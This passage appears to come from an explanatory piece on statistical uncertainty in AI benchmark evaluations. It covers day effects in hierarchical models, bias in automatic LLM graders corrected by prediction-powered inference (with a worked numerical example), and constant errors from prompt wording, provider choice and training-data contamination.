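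A hierarchical model can't estimate variation that the data don't contain. If all runs took place on one day, the day effect can't be separated from the overall mean, and its estimated size depends entirely on the prior assumptions. With three days, the estimated between-day SD is uncertain by about half. A permanent change to the service needs its own term in the model, because the model otherwise assumes that daily levels vary randomly around one centre.

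### Errors that no interval includes

Any interval calculated from the spread of the scores leaves out errors that are the same in every run. Biased grading is a common example. Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and researchers often justify this by showing that its ratings agree well with people's. But in Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect.

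If people also grade a random sample of answers, the evaluator can estimate the automatic grader's bias and subtract it, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader passes 78% of 1,000 answers, which gives a simple interval of ±2.6 points. On another 100 answers, it passes 80 while people pass 74, because it wrongly passes eight and wrongly fails two. The corrected score is 78 − 6 = 72%, with an interval of ±6.6 points. This interval is much wider than the original, which excluded 72%. Using only the 100 human grades would give ±8.6 points.

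Other constant errors need different comparisons. Repeating the evaluation with a second prompt wording, a second provider, or looser resource limits for agents can show how much the score depends on that choice. If a model saw the questions during training, its score may be too high on every run, and measuring by how much requires questions it has not seen. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason.
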